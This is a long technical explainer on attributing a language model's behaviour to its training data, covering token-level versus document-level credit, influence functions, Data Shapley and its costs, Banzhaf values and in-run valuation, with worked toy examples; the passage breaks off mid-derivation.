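# Token-level and sample-level attribution of training data

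## Training samples, tokens and the loss they share

Training data attribution is the attempt to measure how much each piece of a model's training data contributed to what the model does. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) describes several uses for these measurements: choosing better training data, tracing a factual statement to the text the model learned it from, defending against poisoned data, and pricing data. Most methods give each training example one score. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and one of its training examples may be a document thousands of words long in which only a single sentence mattered.

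OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, on 40 gigabytes of web text from which it had deliberately removed non-English pages. The model could still translate a little French. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that after a few example pairs in its prompt, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs to 100. The best system of the time that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5 from French into English. GPT-2's scores were poor but still surprised the team, who then ran a language detector over the corpus and found about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one part in 4,000. The examples in the paper are snippets inside English pages, such as a speaker who says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and then gives the English.

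In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recount the episode as a sign that models can learn a capability from short stretches of text inside documents about something else. The episode alone is only suggestive, because the inference rests on finding French in the corpus, not on retraining GPT-2 without it. Later work comes closer to a test. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found over 30 million translation pairs, across at least 44 languages, in the training data of Google's PaLM model. When they trained small models with and without such text, it substantially affected translation, though the effect shrank as models grew. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) showed that even when less than 1% of a large "English"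 corpus is in other languages, it contains hundreds of millions of foreign words and word pieces. They also showed that a model's performance in a language closely tracks how much of that language the corpus contains. If a model learned some French from six words on an English page, a score per document would credit the whole page.

### Tokens and samples

A language model processes text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while rare strings are split into several shorter tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process at most 1,024 tokens at once.

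A sample is one training example, and it need not be a document. Developers usually pack documents into sequences of fixed size to use the model's full reading length. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how training corpora mark boundaries, states that in the main stage of training "a training sequence is not a document". In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the developers join documents end to end with a marker between them and cut the result into sequences of about 16,000 tokens. One sequence may hold several short documents or a slice from the middle of a long one.

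With packing, standard attention (the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens) also lets a token draw on an unrelated document earlier in the same sequence, according to *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on models of health records. Beam's developers block this, while DeepSeek-V3's do not. Llama 3's developers reported that blocking had "limited impact" in ordinary pretraining but mattered when they continued training on very long sequences.

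An attribution score for a packed sequence covers all the text that happened to be packed into it. Unless attention between documents is blocked, the loss on one document also depends partly on the document before it. Beam's developers cut long documents in different places on each pass over the data, so a sequence scored on the first pass may never recur, though the documents and their tokens do.

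### The loss and one training step

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower a loss. Take a sample of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and write w for the weights. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next:

ℓₜ(w) = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

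A token that the model expected with probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and one it expected with probability 0.01 costs about 4.6. The loss of the sample is the sum:

ℓ(w) = ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)

Some researchers divide this sum by n. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's loss as the mean over its tokens, whereas the mathematics in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) requires the sum. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of samples of equal length, but it can change the ranking of documents of unequal length, because under the mean the same six words of French count for a tenth as much in a page ten times as long.

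The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∇ℓ(w) = ∇ℓ₁(w) + ∇ℓ₂(w) + … + ∇ℓₙ(w)

This line makes token-level attribution possible. Any score that is linear in a sample's gradient splits into one part per token, and the parts sum exactly to the sample's score.

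In stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure, the computer draws a batch B of samples, adds up their gradients, and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. In the notation of Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, with k as the step number and η as the learning rate, which sets the size of the step:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η Σ ∇ℓ(wₖ; z), summed over the samples z in B

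GPT-2's batches held 512 samples, so a single update could combine the gradients of over half a million tokens. Many developers use the Adam optimiser or a variant, which rescales each weight's update using running averages of past gradients. This rescaling isn't additive, so the update can be divided among samples and tokens only approximately.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at some point in training, such as wₖ. The validation loss is the loss on text that developers hold back from training, and it is the usual measure of whether a step helped. The gradient of the validation loss predicts the effect of a very small step. For larger steps, the curvature also matters, and it is described by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. With one weight, a slope of −2 and a curvature of 4, a step of 0.1 changes the loss by about −2 × 0.1 + ½ × 4 × 0.1², or −0.18, whereas the slope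 alone predicts −0.20. With about 1.5 billion weights, GPT-2 would have a Hessian of more than 10¹⁸ entries. Nobody writes out a matrix that large, and attribution methods differ a good deal in how they approximate or avoid it.

### Unit, target and counterfactual

Deng and colleagues reduce every attribution method to three questions: which behaviour to explain, which pieces of training data to credit, and how to measure influence. The behaviour, called the target, is usually the loss on a validation set or on one query. The pieces are called units of attribution, and in the survey they range from single tokens through samples and groups of samples to whole domains. Measures of influence are based on a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened if the unit had been absent or given less weight.

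A model with one weight, w, illustrates how much each choice matters. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on a number x is ½(w − x)². Training to the minimum sets w to the mean, 5. The target is the loss on a validation number, 6, which is 0.5, and we want to know how much credit the 9 deserves for it.

Leave-one-out attribution measures a unit's credit by retraining without it. Without the 9, the mean of the remaining values, 2 and 4, is 3, and the target loss rises to 4.5, so the 9 gets a credit of 4.0. The Shapley value extends this method by averaging the gain from adding a unit over all orders in which the units could be added. Retraining shows how the loss would change if a unit were left out, which is what someone assembling a new dataset would want to know. But it requires at least one more training run for each unit, which is infeasible for a large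 language model.

Another way to value the 9 is to skip it in one step of a run and leave everything else unchanged. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, a step on all three numbers takes w to 1.5, and the target loss is then about 10.1. A step on only 2 and 4 takes w to 0.6, and the loss is about 14.6, so the 9's value for that step is about 4.5. Wang and colleagues build their in-run values from such comparisons at every step. These values describe the run that took place and don't account for how the changed weights would have affected later steps.

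The remaining option, used by influence functions, is to change the weight of the 9 in the training loss slightly, measure how fast the optimum moves, and extrapolate to full removal. At w = 5, the gradient from the 9 is −4 and the curvature is 1. Dividing by the three data points gives a predicted shift in w of −4/3 on removal, so the 9 gets a credit of 1.33. The true shift is −2. This method needs no retraining, but its textbook derivation assumes the model has reached a single best set of weights, and Grosse and colleagues point out that large networks generally haven't.

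So one data point has scores of 4.0, 4.5 and 1.33, all computed correctly. Changing the target can change a score's sign as well as its size. If the validation number is 3 instead of 6, retraining without the 9 lowers the target loss from 2 to 0, so the 9 has a credit of −2 and counts as harmful data.

The unit being scored matters just as much. Suppose that 4 and 9 are two parts of one document, and the validation number is 6 again. Removing the whole document and retraining leaves w at 2 and raises the target loss to 8, a credit of 7.5. Removing only the 4 puts w at 5.5 and slightly lowers the target loss, a credit of −0.375. Removing only the 9 gives a credit of 4.0. The two parts' credits don't add up to the document's 7.5 because each part's effect depends on whether the other is in the training set. Someone scoring the parts separately would therefore consider dropping the 4, even though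 the document's score favors keeping it whole.

The sign of a score is a convention. Wang and colleagues define utility as the change in loss, so helpful data has negative utility. The credits above use the opposite sign, so data that reduces the loss gets positive credit.

### A token as label and as context

The toy example is simpler than text because none of its parts serves as context for another. In text, each token after the first is a label that the model has to predict, and nearly every token is also context for later predictions. In the snippet from GPT-2's corpus, predicting the French words trains the model to produce French. The French words are also context for the English gloss that follows, so predicting the gloss trains the model to translate French into English. If a developer dropped only the loss terms for the French words, the model would still be trained to translate.

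Rathi and Radford define two interventions that differ in whether the model can still use a token as context. Loss masking removes the token's term from the loss but leaves the token in the input. Token removal also replaces the token in the input with a placeholder. Grosse and colleagues make the same distinction for attribution. To erase a token as a label, they set its loss term to zero. Erasing it as an input is harder to define. They chose to set its embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model, to zero, but wrote that they had found no satisfying formulation.

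The phrase "the gradient of a token" is also ambiguous. A model applies the same weights at every position, and the computation at one position affects the predictions made there and at later positions. The sample's gradient is therefore a sum of terms, one for each pair of a position and a label whose loss it affects. Grouping the terms by label gives the gradients ∇ℓₜ from above. Grouping them by position gives the form that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write for a single layer in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution. In this form, each position contributes the product of the layer's input at that position and the gradient of the sample's whole loss with respect to the layer's output at that position. Both groupings add up to the same sample gradient, but a given token's share can differ between them.

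Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text that most influenced a 52-billion-parameter model to complete "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential sequence contained that sentence. Splitting its influence by position gave high credit to the word "of", because the model predicts "hydrogen" from that position. Erasing labels gave the most credit to "hydrogen", and erasing inputs gave it to "water". A token score therefore has no clear meaning unless one knows which role it measures. These results are heatmaps of hand-picked cases, so they do not show which split is more accurate in general.

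### Credit to training data and credit to the prompt

Researchers also score tokens for feature attribution, which credits parts of a trained model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from data attribution, which credits training data. The two fields share much of their mathematics, including Shapley values, and their names can be misleading.

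*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes a given word of a model's answer to tokens in text supplied with the question, such as web pages or a medical database. For each supplied token, the method stores a numerical representation of the words before it. It then finds the stored entries most similar to the context in which the model produced the answer word, and those entries vote on what the word should be. A supplied token gets a high Shapley value if adding it to subsets of the others tends to swing the vote to the right word. The voting scheme comes from earlier work on valuing training data, but *TokenShapley* applies it to text given to the model when it answers. Leaving out that text might change the answer without changing the model.

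The literature does not always separate attribution to training data from attribution to text in the prompt. For example, Deng and colleagues' table of training units lists under "concept" a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that, according to Xiao and colleagues, scores sentences of the context supplied with a question. The two kinds of attribution differ in what the counterfactual changes. If it changes the text in the prompt, the score concerns one answer from a fixed model, whereas a training attribution score concerns the weights and, through them, every answer the model gives.

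## Shapley values of training data and what they cost

If a training set holds two copies of a document, dropping either copy hardly changes the model. Leave-one-out attribution therefore gives both copies almost no credit, even if the model learned something important from them. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each copy's effect over subsets of the training data of every size, including subsets without the other copy. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of players who cooperate. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to machine learning, with units of training data as the players and the trained model's performance as the winnings.

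### The formula and its axioms

Write U(S) for the utility of a subset S of the N units. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/N) Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(N−1, |S|), summed over all subsets S without i

The bracket is the marginal gain from adding i to S, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S| that leave i out. The formula averages the gains within each subset size and then averages over the N possible sizes. Equivalently, the Shapley value of i is the average gain from adding i when the units are added one at a time, taken over all N! orders.

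The one-weight model from the previous section can serve as an example with three players, the training numbers 2, 4 and 9. Training set w to their mean, and the target was the loss ½(w − 6)² on the validation number 6. Suppose the untrained model has w = 0, which gives a loss of 18, and define the utility of a subset as the amount by which training on it reduces that loss. Training on the 2 alone gives a loss of 8 and so a utility of 10. The utility is 16 for the 4 alone, 13.5 for the 9 alone, 13.5 for 2 and 4 together, 17.875 for each of the other two pairs, and 17.5 for all three.

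| Order of arrival | Gain from 2 | Gain from 4 | Gain from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 10 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2, 9, 4 | 10 | −0.375 | 7.875 |
| 4, 2, 9 | −2.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 4, 9, 2 | −0.375 | 16 | 1.875 |
| 9, 2, 4 | 4.375 | −0.375 | 13.5 |
| 9, 4, 2 | −0.375 | 4.375 | 13.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.52 | 6.52 | 7.46 |

The 2 and the 4 both have positive values, although removing either from the full set would slightly lower the loss. Most of their value comes from orders in which they are added first, when training on almost any number is better than no training.

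Four axioms single out the Shapley value:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the utility of the full set, measured from the utility of no data. In the table they add up to 17.5.
- **Symmetry:** two units that bring the same gain to every subset have the same value.
- **Null player:** a unit that never changes the utility has a value of zero.
- **Linearity:** if the utility is a sum of several utilities, a unit's value is the sum of its values under each.

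Linearity is convenient in practice because a document's value for a whole validation set is the sum of its values for the individual examples. The last three axioms alone don't fix the values up to a constant factor, although Ghorbani and Zou state that they do. The Banzhaf value, described below, satisfies all three but isn't a multiple of the Shapley value, so the efficiency axiom is needed to rule it out.

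### The number of trainings

In retraining-based Data Shapley, U(S) is the performance of a model trained on S alone. The method works with any learning algorithm and any unit of data. In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres that had supplied patients to UK Biobank, a medical database, by how much each centre's data helped a classifier predict cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. This may be because age was the strongest predictor overall, but the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham didn't differ significantly.

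Computing exact Shapley values requires the utility of every subset of the training data. N units have 2ᴺ subsets, and each subset needs its own training run. That means about 4.2 million runs for 22 health centres and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 documents.

Permutation sampling is the usual way to approximate Shapley values. It puts the units in a random order, trains a model on the first unit, then on the first two, and so on, and credits each unit with the performance gain from adding it. Each order requires N trainings and gives one sample of every unit's value. The average over many orders approaches the Shapley values.

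Ghorbani and Zou added truncation. Because gains usually shrink as the training set grows, they stop adding units in a given order once the subset's utility is within a chosen tolerance of the full set's utility, and give the remaining units in that order zero credit. This avoids training on the largest subsets, which takes the most compute, but introduces a bias. With a tolerance of 0.5 in the example above, every −0.375 in the table would become zero, removing the evidence that the full set contains one number too many.

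How many orders does one need? Suppose a unit's gains always lie in an interval of width r. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random numbers, limits the chance that the average gain over m random orders misses the true value by ε or more:

P(|average − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/r²)

The chance that this happens to at least one of N units is at most N times as large. Setting that product equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

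m ≥ (r²/2ε²) ln(2N/δ)

which is also the count that Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) use in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*. Take r = 1, an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05. The first factor is then 5,000. For 1,000 documents the logarithm is about 10.6, so the calculation needs about 53,000 orders, or 53 million trainings. If those documents have 500 tokens each, there are 500,000 tokens. The logarithm rises only to 16.8 and the number of orders to about 84,000, but each order now takes 500,000 trainings, for a total of 42 billion. A width of 1 suits a utility between 0 and 1 that never falls when data are added. If a unit can hurt as much as it can help, the width is 2 and all these numbers quadruple.

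Even these counts are too low, because the tolerated error has to shrink with the values. By efficiency, if the full set has a utility of 1, the average value is 1/N. That is 0.001 for a document and 0.000002 for a token, so an error of 0.01 is ten times the average document's value and 5,000 times the average token's. Giving every document a value of 0.001 requires no training and can't distinguish good data from bad, yet it is within 0.01 of the truth for any document worth between 0 and 0.011. Jia and colleagues similarly prove that dividing the utility equally is a fairly good approximation by this measure for learning algorithms whose results barely depend on any single example.

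| Guaranteed error | 1,000 documents | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53 million trainings | 42 billion trainings |
| One tenth of the average value | 530 billion trainings | about 10²⁰ trainings |

Hoeffding's bound is loose because it uses only the range of the gains, and most gains are tiny. If the utility never falls and ends at 1, the gains in one order are non-negative and add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. The mean squared gain per unit is then at most 1/N, and the typical error after m orders is at most about 1/√(Nm). Reducing the error to a tenth of the average value takes about 100N orders, or 100N² trainings. This is 100 million trainings for 1,000 documents and 25 trillion for 500,000 tokens.

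### Group testing and nearest neighbours

Permutation sampling uses each trained model for at most two units, the one just added and the one added next, whereas Jia and colleagues' group testing method uses each model for all units. The method repeatedly draws a random subset, trains on it and records the utility. For every pair of units i and j, this utility counts in favour of i if the subset contains only i, and in favour of j if it contains only j. If subset sizes are drawn with the right probabilities, the averages estimate the difference between the two Shapley values, and efficiency then determines the values themselves. When the error is measured jointly over all values (as the square root of the summed squared errors), the number of trainings grows as N(log N)², compared with N² log N for permutation sampling.

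Several later comparisons, including one of Wang and Jia's (2023) improved version, found no observable benefit from group testing. In *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, Wang and Jia point out that a subset with both units of a pair, or neither, adds nothing to the estimate of the difference between their values. With 1,000 units, only about 13% of the subsets are useful for a given pair. Permutation sampling measures the gains directly, which keeps the variance low when N is small.

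For one kind of model the values have an exact and cheap formula. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new example by a vote among the K most similar training examples. Take K = 1 and one test example, with a utility of 1 if the nearest available training example has the right label and 0 otherwise. Rank the training examples by distance, nearest first, and let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th has the right label and 0 if not. The farthest example matters only when it arrives before all the others, so its value is c_N/N. Exchanging the i-th example for the next one in the ranking matters only if none of the i − 1 nearer examples is present, and this leads to

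φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/i

If three examples, ordered from nearest to farthest, have labels that are right, wrong and right, their values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows as N log N. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million examples. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) propose a more natural utility that requires the same amount of computation and worked better for detecting mislabelled data on most datasets.

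If nearer neighbours get more votes, the exact calculation of Jia and colleagues takes time that grows as Nᴷ. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) describes the unweighted nearest-neighbour classifier as the only commonly deployed model with efficient exact values. One can apply the unweighted classifier's formula to a language model's representations of its training data, but the values then describe the nearest-neighbour classifier and may not describe the language model.

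### What is feasible in 2026

Researchers still compute exact retraining-based values only for a handful of units. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) divided the data of a small classifier into eight groups and trained on all 256 subsets. They used the exact values to test a method that requires less computation, which predicts the outcome of training from the list of groups present. The prediction is a sum of R products, each with one factor per group. Each factor takes one of two values, depending on whether its group is present. With 24 groups and R = 4, the formula has only 192 numbers to fit, compared with 16.8 million possible subsets. Even so, a single product can represent an interaction among all 24 groups. Once the formula fits, researchers can calculate Shapley values from it without further training.

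In the eight-group test, the method used 64 training runs to estimate the Shapley values with a lower average error than the alternatives. Heidari and colleagues also designed a task with 24 groups and strong interactions, and trained a separate small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on each of 1,024 subsets. On new subsets, the mean squared error as a fraction of the variance in outcomes was 0.67 for a formula that adds up fixed contributions and 0.07 for the better of two tensor variants. When they fine-tuned a news classifier, the method's median error in the Shapley values with 128 training runs was 33%, barely better than the additive formula's 36%, and simpler methods did better over the full range of numbers of training runs.

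Sellers of data could also compute Shapley values for whole sources. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 orders of data sources for *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* and stored the utility of each subset to avoid training on it twice. They retrained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, as a stand-in for a language model. For ten sources, Hoeffding's bound guarantees only that the error from 64 orders is at most about 0.22 on a scale where the average value is 0.1, although the real error may be much smaller. With eight sources, 64 orders involve about 190 different subsets on average, so training on all 256 would take only about a third more runs and give exact values. The larger uncertainty is whether the stand-in ranks sources as a language model would, which Xu and colleagues did not test. Their method also scores text quality from token statistics, but it doesn't measure how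 much single tokens contribute to training.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, reduce the number of units instead. For many models, a given prediction depends on a small part of the training data, such as the examples in the same leaf of a decision tree. They call this part the support set, compute Shapley values within it, and assign zero to every example outside it. A support set of 10 examples has 1,024 subsets, whatever the size of the full training set. Support sets of different test examples overlap, so the LSMR algorithm trains on each distinct subset once and reuses the result wherever it applies. Yang and colleagues prove that no correct algorithm can train fewer times. For larger support sets, a second algorithm, LSMR-A, samples subsets and reuses their results in the same way.

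If some outside examples matter a little, the error in a unit's value is at most half the sum of their possible effects on that unit's gains. The bound is half the sum because an outside example comes before the unit in half of all random orders. Yang and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour models, support vector machines, decision trees and graph neural networks. They caution that locality depends on the architecture and may be absent in a densely coupled one. A language model uses the same weights for every prediction, and its structure doesn't identify a small support set for a given sentence.

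### The same document as one player or many

The unit of attribution affects the values as well as the cost. Suppose the model learns something useful only if three tokens, a₁, a₂ and b, are all in the training data, so that the utility is 1 with all three and 0 otherwise. Whichever token is added last gets the whole gain, and each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a value of 1/3. If a₁ and a₂ make up document A, the values of its tokens add up to 2/3. But if the players are instead A and b, each is last in half the orders, so A has a value of 1/2.

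Both numbers are correct, because all four axioms hold in both games. The axioms apply to the players within one game and place no condition on what happens when players merge. This matters a lot for payments, because a seller who registers one document as two could raise their share from a half to two thirds. Redundancy has the same effect. If any one of the three tokens is enough for a utility of 1, the first to arrive gets the gain, and A again gets 2/3 when the players are tokens and 1/2 when they are documents.

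These gaps arise only from interactions among three or more tokens that are spread unevenly over at least two documents. Any utility is a sum of terms, each of which adds a fixed amount c, positive or negative, when all the tokens in some set T are present. By linearity we can value the terms separately, and by the other axioms each token in T gets an equal share of c. If T has one or two tokens, both methods give all of c to one document or half to each of two. If T has three tokens, two from one document and the third from another, the first document gets 2/3 of c when we sum token values and 1/2 when documents are the players. If the three tokens come from three documents, each document gets 1/3 under both methods. The gap can be large when one document holds most of the tokens in T. If T has 100 tokens from one document and one from another, the first document gets 100/101 of c when we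 sum token values and 1/2 when documents are the players.

There is some evidence that such interactions occur outside toy examples. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on varying mixtures of facts about sport and music. On new mixtures, an additive formula explained 58% of the variation in outcomes, a formula with pairwise interactions explained 57%, and their own formula, which allows interactions of any order, explained 67%. These formulas treated groups of examples as units, and nobody has made the same comparison for the tokens of a document.

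The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value from game theory, removes the conflict by fixing the group's total first. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. In the example, that leaves four orders, with b last in two of them, a₁ in one and a₂ in one. So b has a value of 1/2, and each token of A has 1/4. The tokens of A now add up to 1/2, the same as A's value as a single player, and this equality holds for any utility and any grouping. The drawback is that a token's value depends on the boundaries between documents, which may be arbitrary for packed training sequences.

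Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) draw on the Owen value in *Fast-DataShapley* to save computation. When they value an example, they treat the members of its group as separate players and every other group as one player. With 100 examples in ten equal groups, a calculation for one group involves 19 players instead of 100. But their scheme doesn't keep each group's members next to each other in the orders, so it loses the Owen value's guarantee. In the three-token example, it gives a₁ and a₂ 1/3 each and b 1/2, for a total of 7/6. They correct such totals by shifting every value by the same amount, which would leave A with 5/9.

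### Noise and other ways to weight subsets

The formula treats U(S) as a fixed number, but training twice on the same data with a different random start or data order produces models with different losses. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped the first two images of one class in the training order of a small network. Popular influence estimates for an image were high when it came early and much lower when it came later. These estimates take less computation than Shapley values, but the variation in test loss that led to this result also affects the retraining used to compute Shapley values.

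Suppose the utility varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, or half a percentage point of accuracy. A gain is the difference in utility between two runs, so its noise is about 0.007, seven times the average value of one document in a set of 1,000. Reducing this noise alone to a tenth of the average value would require averaging over 5,000 orders, or five million training runs.

Averaging over training runs can also hide differences between data points. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in a tenth of the runs. The average effects are equal, but a developer who retrains once would prefer to remove the first point, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would prefer to remove the second. Wang and colleagues, whose in-run values avoid retraining, add that an average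 over runs doesn't describe the specific model a developer has trained.

One response to noise is to weight the subsets differently. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, describe the general family, called semivalues:

φᵢ = Σ w(|S|) [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

The weights w for the subset sizes 0 to N − 1 add up to 1. The Shapley value gives each size a weight of 1/N, and leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest size. Beta Shapley, which Kwon and Zou introduced in 2022, has two parameters that shift weight towards small or large subsets. Gains tend to be bigger in small subsets, which makes them easier to distinguish from noise.

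The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. Since most subsets contain about half the units, it mainly measures how much a unit adds to subsets of about that size. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the Banzhaf values are 2.88, 5.88 and 6.81. They add up to 15.56 instead of 17.5 because semivalues other than the Shapley value do not satisfy efficiency.

In return, Banzhaf values take far fewer training runs to estimate. A unit's value is the average utility of random subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't, so every run contributes to the estimate for every unit. For an error of 0.01 and a utility between 0 and 1, the same kind of Hoeffding bound as before requires about 212,000 runs for 1,000 documents and 336,000 for 500,000 tokens. The number of runs now grows only logarithmically with the number of units. But the values still shrink as the number of units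 grows, so an estimate with a fixed error of 0.01 is no more informative about a token than before.

Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values give A the same total in the three-token example whether its tokens are valued separately or as one document. Each token has a value of 1/4, and A has 1/2 either way. The two totals always match when two players merge, but they can differ when more do. If the useful fact needed three tokens from A and one from elsewhere, A would have 3/8 by tokens and 1/2 as a document.

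### Whether the axioms justify selecting data

A developer with values for all documents may want to keep the most valuable ones and drop the rest. The axioms give little support for this, because they describe how to fairly divide what the full dataset achieved, whereas selection requires knowing what a smaller dataset would achieve. Symmetry can even make selection worse, since two copies of a good document have the same high value and a developer who takes the top documents will take both.

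Even in the toy example, choosing the number with the highest Shapley value is a mistake if we can keep only one. That number is the 9, and training on it alone would give a utility of 13.5, while training on the 4 alone would give 16.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove a general version of the objection. For any list of Shapley values and any two different training sets, there is a utility with exactly those values under which the first set is at least as good as the second, and another under which it is worse. A rule that uses only the Shapley values must give the same answer in both cases. Its worst-case rate of correct answers when the first set is at least as good and its worst-case rate when the second is better therefore sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The Shapley values cannot distinguish the two cases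 because they reduce the 2ᴺ − 1 numbers that make up a utility on N units to only N numbers. The result also holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

Their example has three clients and a validation set drawn equally from sources A, B and C. In the first case, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and client 3 has data from C. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so the values don't show how much of the validation set a pair of clients covers. Any two clients cover two thirds of it in the first case. In the second, clients 1 and 2 together cover two thirds, while clients 1 and 3 cover all of it.

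A worst case over all possible utilities is a poor guide to typical datasets, and Wang and colleagues also describe when selecting data by Shapley value works. If some data are bad, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the utility, then the clean examples have the highest values and choosing them is optimal. Selection is optimal at every subset size if the utility is an increasing function of a sum of fixed weights, one per unit. In experiments with logistic regression, they flipped varying shares of the labels. With no labels flipped, subsets chosen by Shapley value did slightly better or worse than the average random subset. With many flipped, the chosen subsets matched closely or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. This fits Ghorbani and Zou's finding that mislabelled examples tend to have the lowest values. These results suggest that Shapley values are good for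 detecting errors but poor for choosing among sound documents.

Tian and colleagues accept the criticism and offer a repair, which they call NASH. They compute a separate Shapley value of each training example for each validation example, which takes no additional training, because the runs that give the average accuracy also show which validation examples each model got right. Then they choose the set M that maximises

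Σᵥ −exp(−λ Σᵢ φᵢ(v)), with v running over the validation examples and i over M

where λ is a constant they tune. The exponential flattens out, so further support for a validation example that already has plenty adds little, and a training example that helps a neglected one adds more. A duplicate of a chosen document therefore loses most of its appeal. If one simply summed the values φᵢ(v), linearity would bring back the ordinary Shapley ranking. NASH escapes the impossibility result because it works from a whole table of values, with one column for each validation example.

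The theory behind NASH assumes that each training example either never hurts or never helps the prediction on a given validation example, and Tian and colleagues found that this assumption was seldom violated. In their main comparisons, NASH beat both random selection and the ordinary Shapley ranking at every size they tried, on both clean and noisy data. The improvement comes from the new objective, not from the fairness axioms, and the method still needs Shapley values as input. Once it has them, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples takes under a minute. The largest model tested was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For this model, Tian and colleagues computed the Shapley values with a faster approximation that avoids retraining.

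## Valuing samples during a training run

A training run consists of many small steps, and the gradients at each step closely predict how that step changes the validation loss. In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues introduced, uses these gradients to value samples without retraining. It divides each step's change in validation loss among the samples in that step's batch and adds up each sample's shares over the run. For small steps, the Shapley value has a simple formula, so it can be computed without sampling subsets.

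Valuing samples during a single run also avoids having to choose settings for retraining on less data. Developers usually tune the learning rate and batch size to the amount of data, so it is unclear whether a model trained on half the data should keep the settings chosen for all of it. Wang and colleagues point out that this choice can change the samples' values considerably.

### The utility of part of a batch

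Take step k of a run, with weights wₖ, learning rate η and batch B. For any subset S of the batch, let w(S) be the weights after a step that uses only the samples in S:

w(S) = wₖ − η Σ ∇ℓ(wₖ; z), summed over the samples z in S

Write L for the validation loss. The utility of S at this step is the amount by which the step lowers that loss:

Uₖ(S) = L(wₖ) − L(w(S))

Positive values still mean helpful data, so the formulas below have the opposite signs to those of Wang and colleagues. They switch to this convention when discussing their experiments, where data with "negative value" is harmful.

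In practice, developers average the gradients in a batch, and the formula for w(S) absorbs the division by the batch size into η. The divisor stays the same when S is smaller than B, so leaving out a sample shortens the step and doesn't give the remaining samples more weight.

The utility for the whole run is the sum of Uₖ over all steps, with each step using only those members of S that were in its batch. By linearity, a sample's value for the run is the sum of its values at each step. At steps where it wasn't in the batch, it is a null player and its value is zero. By efficiency, the values at step k add up to L(wₖ) − L(wₖ₊₁). Summing over the run cancels the intermediate losses, so the values of all samples add up to the total fall in validation loss.

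For a smaller set S, each step still starts from the weights that the full batches produced, so the utility isn't the performance of any model that someone could train.

### First-order and second-order values

Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on a training sample z, g* the gradient of the validation loss, and H the Hessian of the validation loss, all at wₖ. For a small change Δ in the weights, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

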